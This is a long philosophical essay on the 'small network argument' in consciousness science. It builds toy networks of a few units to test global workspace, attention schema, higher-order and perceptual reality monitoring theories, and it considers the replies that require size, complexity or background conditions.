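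Each neuron is also far more realistic than W₁. It has a membrane voltage that depends on several electrical currents, it fires when the voltage crosses a threshold, and its signals take a few milliseconds to reach other neurons. A fair comparison would therefore consider the complexity of the parts as well as their number.

A very short stimulus produces a brief pulse of activity that runs up through the columns and dies out. If the stimulus lasts longer than a critical duration, the higher areas become active enough to send signals back down, and these support the activity that started them. Dehaene and Changeux call this sudden spread of activity ignition. It lasts 200 to 300 milliseconds, during which the ignited neurons inhibit the neurons that represent the competing stimulus. A second stimulus in this period produces only a short pulse in the lower areas. They compare this to the attentional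 blink, in which people often miss the second of two things they see in quick succession. Ignition can also happen without a stimulus, and it then blocks outside stimuli in the same way. Dehaene and Changeux suggest this may explain inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in some mental activity fail to notice something obvious in front of them.

The six-unit network has simple counterparts to the critical duration and to the blocking of a second stimulus. Its dim light must last five steps before the activity sustains itself, and W₁ then blocks W₂. Dehaene and Changeux also include a current that represents how awake the brain is, and when it is very low, even a long and intense stimulus does not cause ignition. Raising the constant drain in the six-unit network from 0.2 to 1 has the same effect, because no light can then activate the workspace, however bright or long-lasting.

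The simulated workspace has only two representations at each level, so its 960 neurons don't give it more to be conscious of. They do make the simulation more like a real brain. They produce electrical rhythms like those recorded from people and animals, and two successive peaks in firing when a stimulus enters the workspace, so researchers can compare the model with experiments. The simulation omits some features, including the systems that would select stimuli for their relevance or reward.

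Dehaene and Changeux call their model "highly simplified" and refer to a "minimal network" whose general properties may help clarify what happens in the brain. A simulation can be useful without having every feature of what it simulates. But if this one contains everything in the theory's account of conscious access, the theory implies that a laptop running 960 model neurons has conscious access to one of two stimuli. Otherwise, the theory needs to include the conditions that the simulation lacks.

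The simulation also shows that theories with similar-sounding mechanisms can require different networks. A single column is full of loops, so it is recurrent, and its neurons fire together in short bursts. But its activity ends soon after the stimulus does, and ignition requires the long-distance connections between columns. On Dehaene and Changeux's view, 120 such neurons are therefore not enough for consciousness. They note that Lamme requires less, because he thinks that loops within the visual areas may be enough.

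### Two units for an attention schema

It takes very little to model attention. Let A be a unit that amplifies one of two inputs, with a value between 0, when attention is fully on the left, and 1, when it is fully on the right. A command C, which is either 0 or 1, tells A where to go. Attention takes time to move, so A covers half the remaining distance at each step:

next A = 0.5·A + 0.5·C

A second unit, P, predicts the state of A with a simpler rule:

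next P = C

If attention is on the left and the command is to go right, A takes the values 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, while P goes straight to 1. P inaccurately represents attention as jumping instantly. Within a few steps, however, P is close to attention's actual position, and a controller could use it to decide whether to issue a new command. P is a simplified model of the system's own attention, which is how attention schema theorists usually describe an attention schema.

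Researchers have built larger systems to find out what such a model is useful for. In *A neurologically inspired network model for Graziano’s attention schema theory for consciousness*, Van den Boogaard, Treur and Turpijn (2017) simulated a hunter who imagines prey he wants to catch and, shortly afterwards, a predator he has to avoid. As the theory predicts, the hunter controlled his attention less well when he attended to something without being aware of it.

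Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, gave an attention schema to an artificial agent that learned by trial and error. The agent had to use a paddle to catch a ball, a single black pixel falling through a grid. The agent could move a small window of attention around the grid. At each step, every pixel outside the window had a fifty per cent chance of turning black, which made the ball almost impossible to find there. The schema was a separate display that always showed where the window was. When the researchers removed this display before training, the agent was bad at learning the game. They concluded that even a simple attention schema can greatly help in controlling attention.

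But they had built the schema into the agent, so the experiment could not show whether an agent would develop one by itself. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, changed the game to test this. They gave their agent a second grid containing a three-by-three-pixel black square. The square started in the same position as the attention window, but the agent could move it down, down and left, or down and right, independently of the window. The agent earned up to 4 points for keeping the ball inside the window and up to 2 for catching it. It earned none for keeping the square near the window.

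| Agent | Tracking the ball | Catching the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Learned to move the square itself | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Same agent, with random moves of the square | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Same agent, without the square | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Trained without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| Trained with a square that always copied the window | 3.73 | 1.77 |

The agent clearly relied on the square. To find out whether the square had become an attention schema, the researchers trained another network to locate the window from the square alone. It was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent by guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the square and the window starting together and both moving down, since the network was still right 40 per cent of the time when the square moved at random. A more convincing result is that the network found the window 60 per cent of the time from the game's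 noisy picture alone, and 81 per cent from the picture and the square together. So the square gave the agent information it didn't otherwise have.

The square copied the window only roughly, but the agent did no better with an exact copy. The schema was most useful when about half of the pixels were black. When all the pixels except those in the window were black, the agent could see where the window was and hardly needed the square.

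The networks in this experiment were not tiny. The one that chose the agent's actions had four layers and a second one, used in training, had three, with 1,000 units in each layer. The agent needed these networks to learn a game from a noisy picture, but its attention schema was only the position of a square. Piefke and colleagues count something as an attention schema if it contains information about the state of attention, and P easily meets that condition.

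*Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an attention schema helps agents cooperate, since the theory connects a person's model of their own attention with their model of other people's. The paper compared five arrangements of attention and a network that monitors it. In one game, a team of agents had to avoid ghosts that moved at random, and in another, two agents had to clean a maze as quickly as possible. The best results came from an arrangement in which a recurrent network learned to predict what attention would produce and could switch parts of attention off. The paper describes these results as preliminary and the advantages as marginal, and it acknowledges that the monitoring network is far from a rich and coherent model of attention.

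In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell and Ziman (2024) used agents with the kind of attention found in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Agents with an attention schema were better at classifying what other agents were attending to, and their own attention was easier for others to classify. Pairs of these agents also did better at painting a scene together, which required each to predict the other. The improvement was not explained by the networks being more complex in general.

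All of these experiments test whether an attention schema is useful. They support the idea that brains might have evolved one, but they are not evidence that the agents have experiences. They also make it harder to claim that only a very complex system could model attention.

### Why attention schema theory is half exempt

In 2020, Doerig and colleagues thought that the small network argument seemed not to apply to attention schema theory, because the theory requires a model of what attention *is*, not just where it is directed. The model has to describe attention as the ethereal thing that people know as consciousness, which plausibly takes a reasonable amount of complexity. But they added that the argument may apply after all if modelling attention only means having a map of where the system is processing information more deeply.

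In *Higher-order theories do just fine*, a reply to the 2020 paper, Michel and Lau were not convinced by the exemption. They asked whether researchers couldn't build fairly simple networks and agents that model attention at least to some degree. The agents that catch balls and avoid ghosts suggest that they can. The paper about the black square, which shares an author, Adrien Doerig, with the 2020 paper, concludes that an attention schema emerges in "simple learning systems".

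However, the black square represents where attention is, so the distinction in the 2020 paper still matters. According to *The attention schema theory* (Webb and Graziano, 2015), a person who attends to an apple at first has no awareness to report. She says she is aware of the apple only because her brain also models its own attention. This schema leaves out the mechanism of attention and instead depicts awareness, a mysterious and physically impossible property.

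P also leaves out the mechanism, along with everything else except a position. But leaving out physical details is different from representing something as non-physical. A map of the London Underground leaves out the steel and concrete without representing the trains as non-physical. If an attention schema only had to omit the neurons, P would be an excellent one, because omitting things takes no units. To represent attention as an ethereal power, though, a system presumably needs some idea of what powers and physical things are, and neither P nor the black square has anything like that.

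One could connect P to a unit that plays a recording of "I am aware of the light on the right" whenever P is at 1. The network would then make the right report for roughly the right reason, since the report depends on a model of attention. But the network is much like Block's machine with the tape recording of "ouch", and hardly anyone would think it believes what it says. An attention schema theorist who agrees can reasonably say that the theory requires a real belief. Doerig and colleagues would then ask which systems other than humans have such beliefs, and what makes them beliefs.

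### Two stages, and a very large broadcaster

A network for higher-order theory can also have just two units. One unit, V, becomes more active as a light gets brighter, and the other, H, switches on when V's activity is above 0.5. H then represents, in a minimal sense, that the system is seeing the light. If a dim light brings V only to 0.4, V can still trigger a button press while H stays off, which would count as unconscious seeing. If the theory requires only a second stage of processing, this network is conscious according to the theory.

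V excites H just as the thermostat's sensory neuron excites its second neuron, so the wiring cannot explain why H would represent seeing while the thermostat's second neuron switches a heater. The difference must come from what the rest of the system does with the signal, and the two-unit network has no other parts. This is a good reason to deny that H represents anything about V. Michel and Lau accordingly say that a few nodes in a hierarchy do not satisfy higher-order theories, which require a second stage with much greater abilities.

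But some systems that broadcast are not small. Doerig and colleagues say one can also see a workspace structure in the immune system and in the vegetative nervous system, which regulates functions such as heartbeat and digestion. When certain immune cells recognise a germ, they multiply and release chemical signals that travel through the blood and change what many other kinds of cell do. The immune system has billions of cells, many specialised processes and a memory, which is why vaccines work. Global workspace theorists don't usually think it is conscious, or at least not separately from the person it belongs to.

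Workspace theorists can point out that the immune system has no single winner. It can fight a cold and an infected cut at the same time, so it lacks the limited capacity of a workspace. The six-unit network does have a single winner, but hardly any specialised processes. To exclude both systems, a theorist has to require limited capacity and a large number of specialised processes, and then explain how large that number has to be.

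## Requiring size, complexity or richer functions

A theorist who denies premise 2 in order to exclude a six-unit workspace has to require something that the six units lack. The strength of this reply depends on what that requirement is and whether critics could meet it by adding a few more units.

### A minimum number of neurons

J. G. Taylor, a mathematician with his own theory of consciousness, commented on the small network argument in the same issue of *Neural Networks*. The blog post *The Small Network Argument* (2009) quotes a passage in which he finds it disturbing that so many models fail the test, which he takes to cover networks of roughly 10 to 100 neurons. According to Doerig and colleagues, he claimed that full consciousness occurs only in networks with many neurons.

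Taylor had good reason to want such a rule. *CODAM* (Taylor, 2007) links consciousness to the control of attention, and in particular to a copy of the command that moves attention. The copy lets the brain anticipate the result and correct errors sooner. Taylor points out that engineers use the same technique to make any control system faster and more accurate. But the technique also works in tiny control systems. In the two-unit attention schema described earlier, P copies the command C and reaches attention's destination before attention does.

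Requiring more neurons rules out little, because neurons are easy to add. Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its immediate neighbours. That is within a factor of ten of the number in a human brain, but they see no obvious reason why the line would be more capable of consciousness than three neurons in a row. If the connections run both ways, the line is also recurrent, so it is a counterexample to the claim that recurrence and a large number of neurons are sufficient for consciousness.

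Doerig and colleagues add that millions of neurons that all do the same thing behave like a single neuron. Any small network can therefore be enlarged by copying its units. Replacing each unit in the six-unit workspace with ten million identical copies gives a network with sixty million neurons, competition and broadcasting, but it still only presses a left or a right button.

Taylor could reasonably refuse to count the copies. The requirement would then be about how many neurons do different things, which is closer to complexity than to size.

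### Complexity in nine neurons

Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed a measure of complexity in 1998, several years before Tononi published integrated information theory. They looked for a functional cluster, a group of neurons that interact strongly with one another and only loosely with the rest of the network. The cluster must also have a rich repertoire of internal states. Herzog and colleagues describe nine neurons that meet both conditions.

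The nine neurons form three clusters of three, with very weak connections between the clusters. Each neuron can be in many different states, such as different firing rates, and a string of p binary digits, or bits, labels each state. With p = 3, there are 2³ = 8 states, from 000 to 111. The three neurons in a cluster settle on a common state by majority vote, one bit at a time. Suppose that they start at 101, 001 and 110:

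| Bit | Time taken | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 ms | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second | 50 ms | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Third | 25 ms | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |

After 175 milliseconds, all three neurons are in state 101. Each bit takes half as long as the one before, so p bits take 200 × (1 − 1/2ᵖ) milliseconds, which is less than 200 however large p is. The total has to be short because the neurons must interact within the few hundred milliseconds that a stimulus seems to need to become conscious.

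This makes the network arbitrarily complex. Three independent neurons with p bits each would hold 3p bits in total, but three neurons that always agree hold only p. The difference, 2p bits, measures how strongly they depend on one another. Tononi and Edelman's index for a functional cluster is roughly this number divided by the dependence between the cluster and everything outside it. If p = 3 and the cluster shares only 0.06 bits with the other six neurons, the index is 6/0.06 = 100, and weaker connections to those neurons raise it without limit. The repertoire also grows with p. Each cluster has 1,024 common states at ten bits per neuron and over a million at twenty.

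The example puts the complexity inside the neurons. Real neurons could not do this for long, because with ten bits the last vote would take about 0.2 milliseconds, and a single nerve impulse lasts about one millisecond. If each neuron can only be on or off, a cluster of three can agree on only one bit. So the example does not rule out a version of the measure that allows only simple neurons and sets a high threshold. A requirement of 1,000 bits would then exclude every network with fewer than 1,000 neurons. But if a theory is about information, it is hard to see why a thousand bits should count when a thousand simple parts hold them but not when three complicated parts do.

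Other measures of complexity have their own problems. A network needs very few parts to behave in complicated ways over time. According to Herzog and colleagues, three neurons, each described by a single equation, can settle down, oscillate or behave chaotically. One could instead measure complexity by the length of the shortest full description of a network's wiring. Every small network of simple units would get a low score, and so would the line of ten billion neurons, because "connect each neuron to its neighbours" is a short description. But networks wired at random would get the highest scores.

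Two networks of the same size can behave in simple or complex ways depending on their connections, so complexity clearly matters. Herzog and colleagues ask how much complexity is sufficient for consciousness, on which mathematical measure, and why. The natural answer is that a network needs the complexity required to perform the right functions, but the theorist then has to say which functions those are.

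### Thought and concepts

Being clever is not enough to make a system conscious. Herzog and colleagues point out that a basic calculator is better than most people at working out the square root of 2, presumably without being conscious. The human brain also does difficult things unconsciously. Doerig and colleagues cite experiments in which people processed the meaning of words they had not consciously seen, and others in which expert chess players unconsciously analysed chess situations.

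Michel and Lau think higher-order theories set the right requirements. On Rosenthal's version, the higher-order state need not be a conscious thought, but it must use concepts, as a thought does. Whether a small network can have concepts depends on what concepts are, which is disputed. Michel and Lau doubt that small networks can currently have genuine concepts, or anything like a language of thought, the philosopher Jerry Fodor's term for a system of mental symbols that combine by rules, much as words combine into sentences.

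A small network can easily combine symbols if it has few things to represent. Imagine a device with a lamp and a buzzer on each side. One unit stands for light, another for sound, a third for left and a fourth for right. By turning on one unit for light or sound and one for left or right, the device can represent four situations, including ones it has never encountered. A theory could exclude this device by requiring the ability to form thoughts of any length, such as the thought that the lamp is to the left of the buzzer that is to the left of the other lamp. But the rules for building sentences of any length can be very short, as long as there is memory to store the results.

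A better objection is that the device does nothing with its four "thoughts". It can't work out that a light on the left is not on the right, for example, or be surprised by an unexpected sound. On this view, having a concept means being able to reason with it, so no single unit or pair of units could be a concept without that ability.

The more a theorist demands of concepts, though, the harder it is to explain how babies could be conscious. Critics have long complained that higher-order theories require too much conceptual sophistication, and a natural defence is that the necessary concepts can be simple. A theorist can combine this defence with the demand for richer concepts only if there is a standard that babies meet and small networks don't.

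### Telling perception from imagination

Lau's own version of higher-order theory, perceptual reality monitoring, relies less on concepts. Michel, in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, starts from the fact that neurons fire for many reasons. Neurons that normally signal a face also fire spontaneously, sometimes as strongly as when a face is present. Visual areas also carry information about objects a person is only remembering, and expecting an object can activate its representation before it appears. Someone who treated all these signals as accurate would often see faces that weren't there.

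The brain therefore needs a mechanism, which Michel calls the discriminator, to determine which signals reflect the world right now. It probably combines several cues, including how far a signal rises above the usual level of noise and whether it changes with the person's intentions, because people can usually change what they imagine at will. The discriminator produces something like a pointer in a computer program, which gives the address where the picture is stored instead of copying it. If the signal for a red dot is at address 101, the output amounts to "101 reflects the world as it is right now".

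This output goes to the system that forms beliefs, and it gives the person a strong tendency to believe there is a red dot. The tendency remains even if somebody tells her there isn't one. According to the theory, she consciously sees the dot if the discriminator sends such a pointer to the belief system. If it doesn't, she may still process the dot, but unconsciously.

The theory is attractive partly because it can explain some strange cases. People with blindsight have damage to the first visual area of the cortex and can respond to things that they say they don't see. On Michel's account, the damage reduces both the signals and the noise, but the discriminator is still set for the old level of noise, so it rejects real signals as too weak. The theory also applies to images that a tiny projector on a contact lens keeps in the same place on the retina. Things in the outside world don't usually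 follow people's eye movements, so the discriminator should reject such an image, and in most experiments the image does disappear.

In their reply to Doerig and colleagues, Michel and Lau list three things that the mechanism must do:

- distinguish signals that the brain generates itself from signals with an outside cause
- distinguish meaningful signals from noise
- send its output to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions.

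They regard the last as the most important, because a discriminator that affects no beliefs isn't performing its function. They added in 2020 that no AI system at the time did all this, whether its network was large or small.

### A discriminator with one unit

Three units are enough for the first two tasks in a small world. In this made-up network, unit V responds to a light, and a memory unit, I, can also activate V when the device recalls the light. Noise adds up to 0.2 to V. The discriminator, D, switches on when V − I is above 0.3.

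| Situation | I | V | V − I | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A light of brightness 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 | on |
| A memory of that light | 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.2 | off |
| Noise alone | 0 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | off |

V can be in exactly the same state during a perception and a memory. D tells them apart by subtracting a copy of the memory signal, which it receives. The threshold of 0.3 is an assumption about the amount of noise, and Michel thinks the brain's discriminator may well rely on such assumptions instead of measuring the noise.

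The network has a crude counterpart of blindsight. If damage cuts V's activity to a third, the light brings V to between 0.2 and 0.27, while noise alone never takes it above 0.07. V could still reliably trigger a button press when the light comes on, but D would stay off.

Michel and Lau call this task fairly challenging for the brain, and they are surely right. Memories and expectations reach the visual areas from many places, so there is no single number to subtract. Voluntary control is an unreliable cue too, because, as Michel notes, people also change what they see by moving their eyes. But the task is hard because brains have so many signals to sort, and a device with one light and one memory can do the same task with very little machinery.

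### "General" and "rational"

That leaves the system for belief and decision, which is much harder to dismiss as something a few units could do. Suppose that the device has two lights, and each one means that the lever next to it will deliver something. Sometimes the left lever gives food and the right one water, and sometimes it is the other way round. Sixteen units could handle this:

- six to monitor the two lights, as above
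- two for the beliefs that the left or the right light is on
- two for hunger and thirst
- four that each combine one belief with one need
- two for the levers.

The device can learn which lever gives what if the connections from the four combining units to the levers get stronger when a lever delivers what the device needs. It then presses the lever that best serves its stronger need, given what it "believes" about the lights. Decision theorists often define a rational choice as the one that best serves an agent's goals given its beliefs, and by that definition the device may be more consistently rational than most people.

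It is also general, in a limited sense. Only two facts and two needs matter in its world, and it can use either fact to serve either need. Michel and Lau mean something broader. Their general system presumably lets a person use what she sees for almost any purpose, including ones nobody has thought of before. A person who sees a red dot can wonder whether it is paint, warn a friend about it or write a poem about it.

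But their reply doesn't define "general", and a definition that is both absolute and realistic is hard to find. No brain can form every possible belief, so the requirement can't be unlimited generality. Requiring human generality would probably exclude mice, and perhaps babies. A requirement somewhere between sixteen units and a mouse, which has about seventy million neurons, would fit most people's opinions about which systems are conscious, but only because someone chose it to fit them. Nothing in the theory would explain why the line belongs there.

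Michel describes a much more persuasive artificial system, a robot with colour sensors, a discriminator and a general, rational system for forming beliefs. It could report, "I know that there's nothing red out there," and add that it still has the urge to believe otherwise. If its sensors responded almost identically to red and blue, it could say that the two looked the same to it, though it knew people gave them different names. Michel suggests that such a robot is as good a guess as any of what a conscious machine would be like. He quotes Lau, who asks what would be more plausible and lists "a simple network capable of global broadcast" among the poor alternatives.

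Lau is in effect using the small network argument against his rivals. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because his robot comes with a general reasoning system and the broadcasting network doesn't. A global workspace theorist could give her network the same reasoning system and ability to talk, and it would then seem much more like a conscious being. If Lau's robot had only sixteen units and two levers, few people would think its discriminator made it conscious.

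### Whether the addition does the explaining

The reasoning system may then provide most of the explanation, as Doerig and colleagues warned could happen with an extra ingredient. If the talking robot is conscious and the sixteen-unit device isn't, the general reasoning system can explain the difference, but the discriminator can't, because both have a discriminator.

Michel and Lau have a good answer to the charge that they added the belief system just to escape the small network argument. The discriminator's purpose is to control which signals a person believes, so a discriminator makes little sense without beliefs. But the belief system can't explain masking. A person in a masking experiment has the same general ability to reason on the trials where she sees the arrow and on the trials where she misses it, so something else must make the difference, and it could well be the discriminator.

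The discriminator and the belief system may therefore explain different things. If perceptual reality monitoring is right, the discriminator explains why a person sees one arrow and misses another. It explains much less about why a person is conscious at all and a small device is not, which is the question at issue in the small network argument. Most of that explanation would have to come from an account of general reasoning, which the theory doesn't contain.

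The same is true of a workspace theorist who relies on the sophistication of the specialised processes. Broadcasting may determine which of the processes' results a person is conscious of, but the sophistication of those processes would distinguish the person from the six-unit network.

### Precise theories and vague ones

These replies face the same dilemma that Doerig and colleagues found in higher-order theory. Critics can usually build a small version of a precise mechanism, while a theory that relies on something as loosely defined as human thought faces the other systems argument. A theorist can escape that argument by giving an exact computational definition of thought, but a small network may then satisfy the definition. Doerig and colleagues think vague mechanisms only "camouflage" the question of whether a small system would be conscious.

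Michel and Lau accept that a theory of consciousness should apply to systems other than humans. They say that an artificial system with the right kind of monitoring, belief and decision-making would be conscious in principle, but that building one may be much harder than people think. Many people might accept that an AI system was conscious if it behaved exactly like a human and its inner workings were known to compute the same things as ours in the same way. Michel and Lau doubt that anyone will ever have such a system, especially since it would have to keep up with a human in real time.

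They also think philosophers have exaggerated multiple realizability. They say nobody can build a reality monitor out of Swiss cheese. Some jobs have few good solutions, and artificial networks that learn to do what a brain does often come to resemble it without being designed to. An efficient reality monitor, with all the sensory and reasoning systems it needs, might have to be so much like a nervous system that it would essentially be biological.

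This is plausible as a prediction about engineering, but it doesn't help much in determining which systems are conscious. It can classify a perfect functional copy of a human and a lump of cheese, but most of the interesting cases are in between. The theory would need a more exact account of belief and reasoning to classify a bee, or a robot that shares only some of our inner workings.

Perhaps a sharp line is too much to ask for. Most ordinary words are vague, and we can call a man with two hairs bald without knowing how many hairs would make him not bald. Similarly, Michel and Lau can confidently say that two units have no concepts while admitting that they aren't sure about bees. This works well if consciousness itself has borderline cases. Doerig and colleagues leave open whether consciousness comes in degrees or is either present or absent. If there is always a fact about whether a system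 has any experience at all, a vague theory leaves some of those facts out.

Some researchers reject the terms of the dilemma. *Criteria for empirical theories of consciousness should focus on the explanatory power* (2021), a comment on the 2020 paper, objects that most of the criteria compare systems by what they do, whereas scientific theories of consciousness are about mechanisms. A theory could then be completely precise and still refer to neurons, just as a theory of digestion refers to enzymes. It would clearly imply that a computer isn't conscious, though its supporters would have to defend the restriction to neurons.

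But requiring biological detail doesn't exclude small systems. Michel and Lau ask whether a loop between the thalamus and the cortex, or a particular type of synapse, would still be conscious in isolation from the rest of the brain, and a precise biological theory has to answer this too. The commentators on the 2020 paper seem to have broadly agreed that a theory needs cases with both a conscious and an unconscious version, but they did not agree as broadly on the other criteria.

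A mechanism can be precise and still need a great many parts, so the dilemma is not a matter of logic. For instance, a theory could require a workspace that selects among at least a million different contents, and no six-unit network would qualify. But Doerig and colleagues would call that number arbitrary unless the theory explained why it should be a million and not a thousand.

A theory of consciousness with a threshold like the critical mass in nuclear physics would be precise, apply to any system and exclude small networks for a reason. A sixty-kilogram ball of pure uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction by itself, but a ten-kilogram ball can't because too many neutrons escape through its surface. Physicists can calculate the critical mass from facts about neutrons, so the threshold isn't arbitrary. The closest thing in current theories of consciousness is the ignition that Dehaene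 and Changeux simulated, in which activity above a certain level suddenly sustains itself. But that threshold is in the strength and duration of a signal, and a network of six units also has one.

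## Making the mechanism's effect depend on its surroundings

A theorist can reject premise 1 by accepting that six units broadcast but denying that her theory implies they are conscious. On her view, broadcasting produces experiences only inside a system that already meets certain background conditions, and she never meant to claim more. Similarly, a key opens a door only if it is in the right lock. The six-unit workspace would have the mechanism but not the background conditions it needs to produce experiences.

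### Core and total realizers

In 1981, the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker distinguished between the core realizer and the total realizer of a mental state. The core realizer is the state of whichever part of the system most obviously plays the mental state's causal role. The total realizer is the core realizer plus everything else that must be in place for it to play that role. Only the total realizer is sufficient for the mental state.

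Suppose that in humans the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, plays the role of pain. C-fibres firing in a dish don't cause wincing, worry or a desire for the firing to stop, so a functionalist has no reason to think anything in the dish is in pain. The firing is the core realizer of pain, and the total realizer also includes the connections that give the firing its usual effects. On the small network argument, broadcasting is the total realizer of consciousness, but the theorist replies that it is only the core realizer.

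Neuroscientists rely on a similar idea when they look for the neural correlate of consciousness. Chalmers (2000) gave the standard definition in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?* A neural system N is the correlate if it meets two requirements:

- Each relevant state of N is sufficient, under conditions C, for a corresponding state of consciousness.
- N is minimal. As Noë and Thompson quote Chalmers, this means that no proper part of N has states that would suffice.

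Chalmers suggests that C should be normal brain functioning, which allows unusual inputs and some brain stimulation but not lesions. He remarks that nobody expects a piece of cortex in a jar to be conscious just because it is in the right state.

The two requirements affect each other. If C already includes a working brainstem, N doesn't need to contain one, so minimality excludes it from N. If C includes nothing, N has to contain everything that consciousness needs. A researcher can therefore truthfully report that some small region is sufficient for seeing a face, because "sufficient" is short for "sufficient in a brain that is otherwise working normally". The small network argument leaves out the condition that the rest of the brain is working normally.

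### What theorists put in the background

Consciousness can depend on things that are not part of its total realizer. Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020), in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, distinguish two ways in which something can enable consciousness. It can be a cause, in which case something else could have the same effect, just as a burning cigarette could start a forest fire instead of lightning. Or it can be constitutive, meaning that it is part of the physical basis of consciousness, so that nothing can be conscious without it or an equivalent.

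One can tell these apart, at least in principle, by replacing the thing in question and seeing if the experience remains. The vision scientists Davida Teller and Edward Pugh, whom Noë and Thompson quote, reasoned this way about the eye in 1983. They thought a person without a retina would presumably still see if someone could stimulate the right neurons properly. The retina would then be only a cause of seeing.

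Theorists have proposed at least six background conditions:

- **Arousal.** The brainstem and parts of the thalamus keep the cortex awake, and damage to them can cause a coma. Bayne and colleagues think that some of these structures may only adjust how excitable the cortex is, which would make them causes. Others, which tie distant areas of the cortex together, may be constitutive.
- **A body to regulate.** Anil Seth thinks that the brain makes predictions first of all to keep the body alive, and that the experience of being a self depends on predictions about the body's internal state. Antonio Damasio also gives the brain's representation of the body a central role.
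- **Perception and action.** Externalists think that the physical basis of consciousness extends beyond the brain into the body and the environment. On Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë's theory, for example, seeing something involves knowing how it would look if one moved.
- **Memory.** Gerald Edelman thought that basic consciousness arises when the brain connects what it currently perceives with memories of what has been good or bad for the animal.
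- **Belief and reasoning.** Michel and Lau require the brain's reality monitor to feed a general system for forming beliefs.
- **A living substrate.** Michel and Lau also say it isn't clear that engineers could easily find an alternative to "a metabolically self-regulating nervous system". They cite the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that the chemistry of living cells affects what a nervous system does in ways that computers don't copy.

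Most of these researchers proposed their condition as a central part of their own theory, not as a background for someone else's mechanism. A global workspace theorist who adds Seth's requirement of a body, or O'Regan and Noë's requirement of sensorimotor loops, may end up adopting most of the theory it came from.

### Conditions on running and conditions on working

Many of the background conditions that global workspace theorists mention don't help with the small network problem. The wakefulness current in Dehaene and Changeux's simulation, for example, explains why a brain under anaesthesia doesn't broadcast. The six-unit network does broadcast, so it already has whatever it needs in place of wakefulness. Lamme's observation that recurrent processing disappears under anaesthesia has the same limitation, because it concerns when recurrence happens, not when recurrence fails to produce an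 experience.

To answer the small network argument, a theorist needs a condition that can be absent while the mechanism runs normally. Wallace (2005), in *A modular network treatment of Baars’ Global Workspace consciousness model*, comes closer to providing one. His mathematical model gives an "essential role for embedding contexts", meaning that what the workspace does depends on the larger systems around it. But he presents his results as necessary conditions, so the model doesn't imply that anything with a workspace and a context is conscious.

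The main version of workspace theory gives the body and senses little role as background conditions. As Bayne and colleagues read it, an isolated piece of brain would be conscious if it had global ignition involving the parietal and frontal areas of the cortex, or something that did the same job, even without input from the body or the world. On their similar reading of higher-order theory, an isolated system is conscious if and only if it can produce the right higher-order representations. A workspace theorist who accepts their reading of workspace theory can't say that the six-unit network lacks experiences because it lacks a body.

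Lamme has even fewer conditions to choose from. He thinks experience comes before any activity at the front of the brain, so he can't easily make belief, reasoning or the ability to report part of the background. He could require an awake visual system that has already picked out complex features, but these are properties of the visual areas themselves, so he would be adding to the mechanism rather than describing its surroundings.

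The reply suits attention schema theory better, because the theory is about a belief, and a belief needs a system that can use it. If nothing uses the attention schema, it can't lead to any belief, just as C-fibres in a dish can't lead to wincing. An attention schema theorist can therefore say that P, the unit that predicts attention in the two-unit example, is at most a core realizer and lacks the rest of what a belief requires. This requirement follows from what the theory was meant to explain, so she isn't adding it just to save the theory.

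### Whether the background does the explaining

Doerig and colleagues' warning about extra ingredients also applies to background conditions, because the brain around a workspace might explain more than the workspace does. When someone says that a mechanism is necessary but not sufficient, they ask how much of the variance it explains, which is roughly how much of the difference between conscious and unconscious cases is due to it.

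The difficulty is that this has no single answer when two things work only together. Let M be 1 if a system has the mechanism running and 0 if it doesn't, let B do the same for the background, and suppose that a system is conscious exactly when M × B = 1. If a proportion m of systems have the mechanism, a proportion b have the background, and the two are independent, then the share of the variance that M explains by itself is

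b(1 − m) / (1 − mb)

and the share for B is the same with m and b swapped. The result depends heavily on which systems one looks at:

| Systems compared | m | b | Explained by mechanism | Explained by background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen and unseen arrows in awake people | 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Workspaces in brains and on benches | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 100% |
| An even mixture of everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 33% |

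In the last row, the remaining third is due to the combination. Ordinary causes work the same way. When a match lights in a room, striking it explains why it lit at that moment, because the oxygen was there before and after. In a factory that strikes every match but keeps half of them in pure nitrogen, oxygen would explain which ones lit, but striking would still be a cause of their lighting.

This is a good answer to the charge that a mechanism with background conditions explains nothing, but it doesn't restore the theory's original ambition. Chalmers distinguishes the correlate of a particular content, such as seeing a face, from the correlate of a background state of consciousness, such as being awake or dreaming. If the workspace works only in a system with the right background, it may well be the correlate of contents. The theorist would still have to explain the background state, which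 separates a person from a device on a bench.

The theorist also has to give up identifying consciousness with broadcasting. If consciousness is broadcasting, it can't disappear when someone builds the workspace on a bench, just as water doesn't stop being H₂O when someone carries it to another room. She can instead identify consciousness with the total realizer, meaning broadcasting in the right surroundings. Plenty of things depend on their surroundings in this way. Being a goalkeeper, for example, takes a team and a game. But then she can't conclude that an octopus is conscious just because it has a workspace, without first knowing whether that workspace has the right surroundings.

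### Small versions of the background

A critic can also try to build a small version of the background. The six-unit network already has lights to perceive, buttons to press and a fading memory of what was in the workspace. One more unit could control arousal by raising the constant drain. Wheels and a battery could give the network a body. An eighth unit would register when the charge was low and turn up the signal from the light over the charger. A ninth would be the slow unit that clears the workspace. The sixteen-unit device that chooses between food and water would add beliefs and needs of a sort. The resulting robot would have 25 units, and most people would be about as sure that it feels nothing as they were about the six-unit network.

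Supporters of the conditions can object that these are toy versions. An organism has to keep replacing its own parts or it dies, whereas a robot with a flat battery can be stored for a year and still work afterwards. But requiring a living substrate still wouldn't exclude every small system. Two neurons in a dish are alive, and a bacterium regulates its own chemistry without any neurons.

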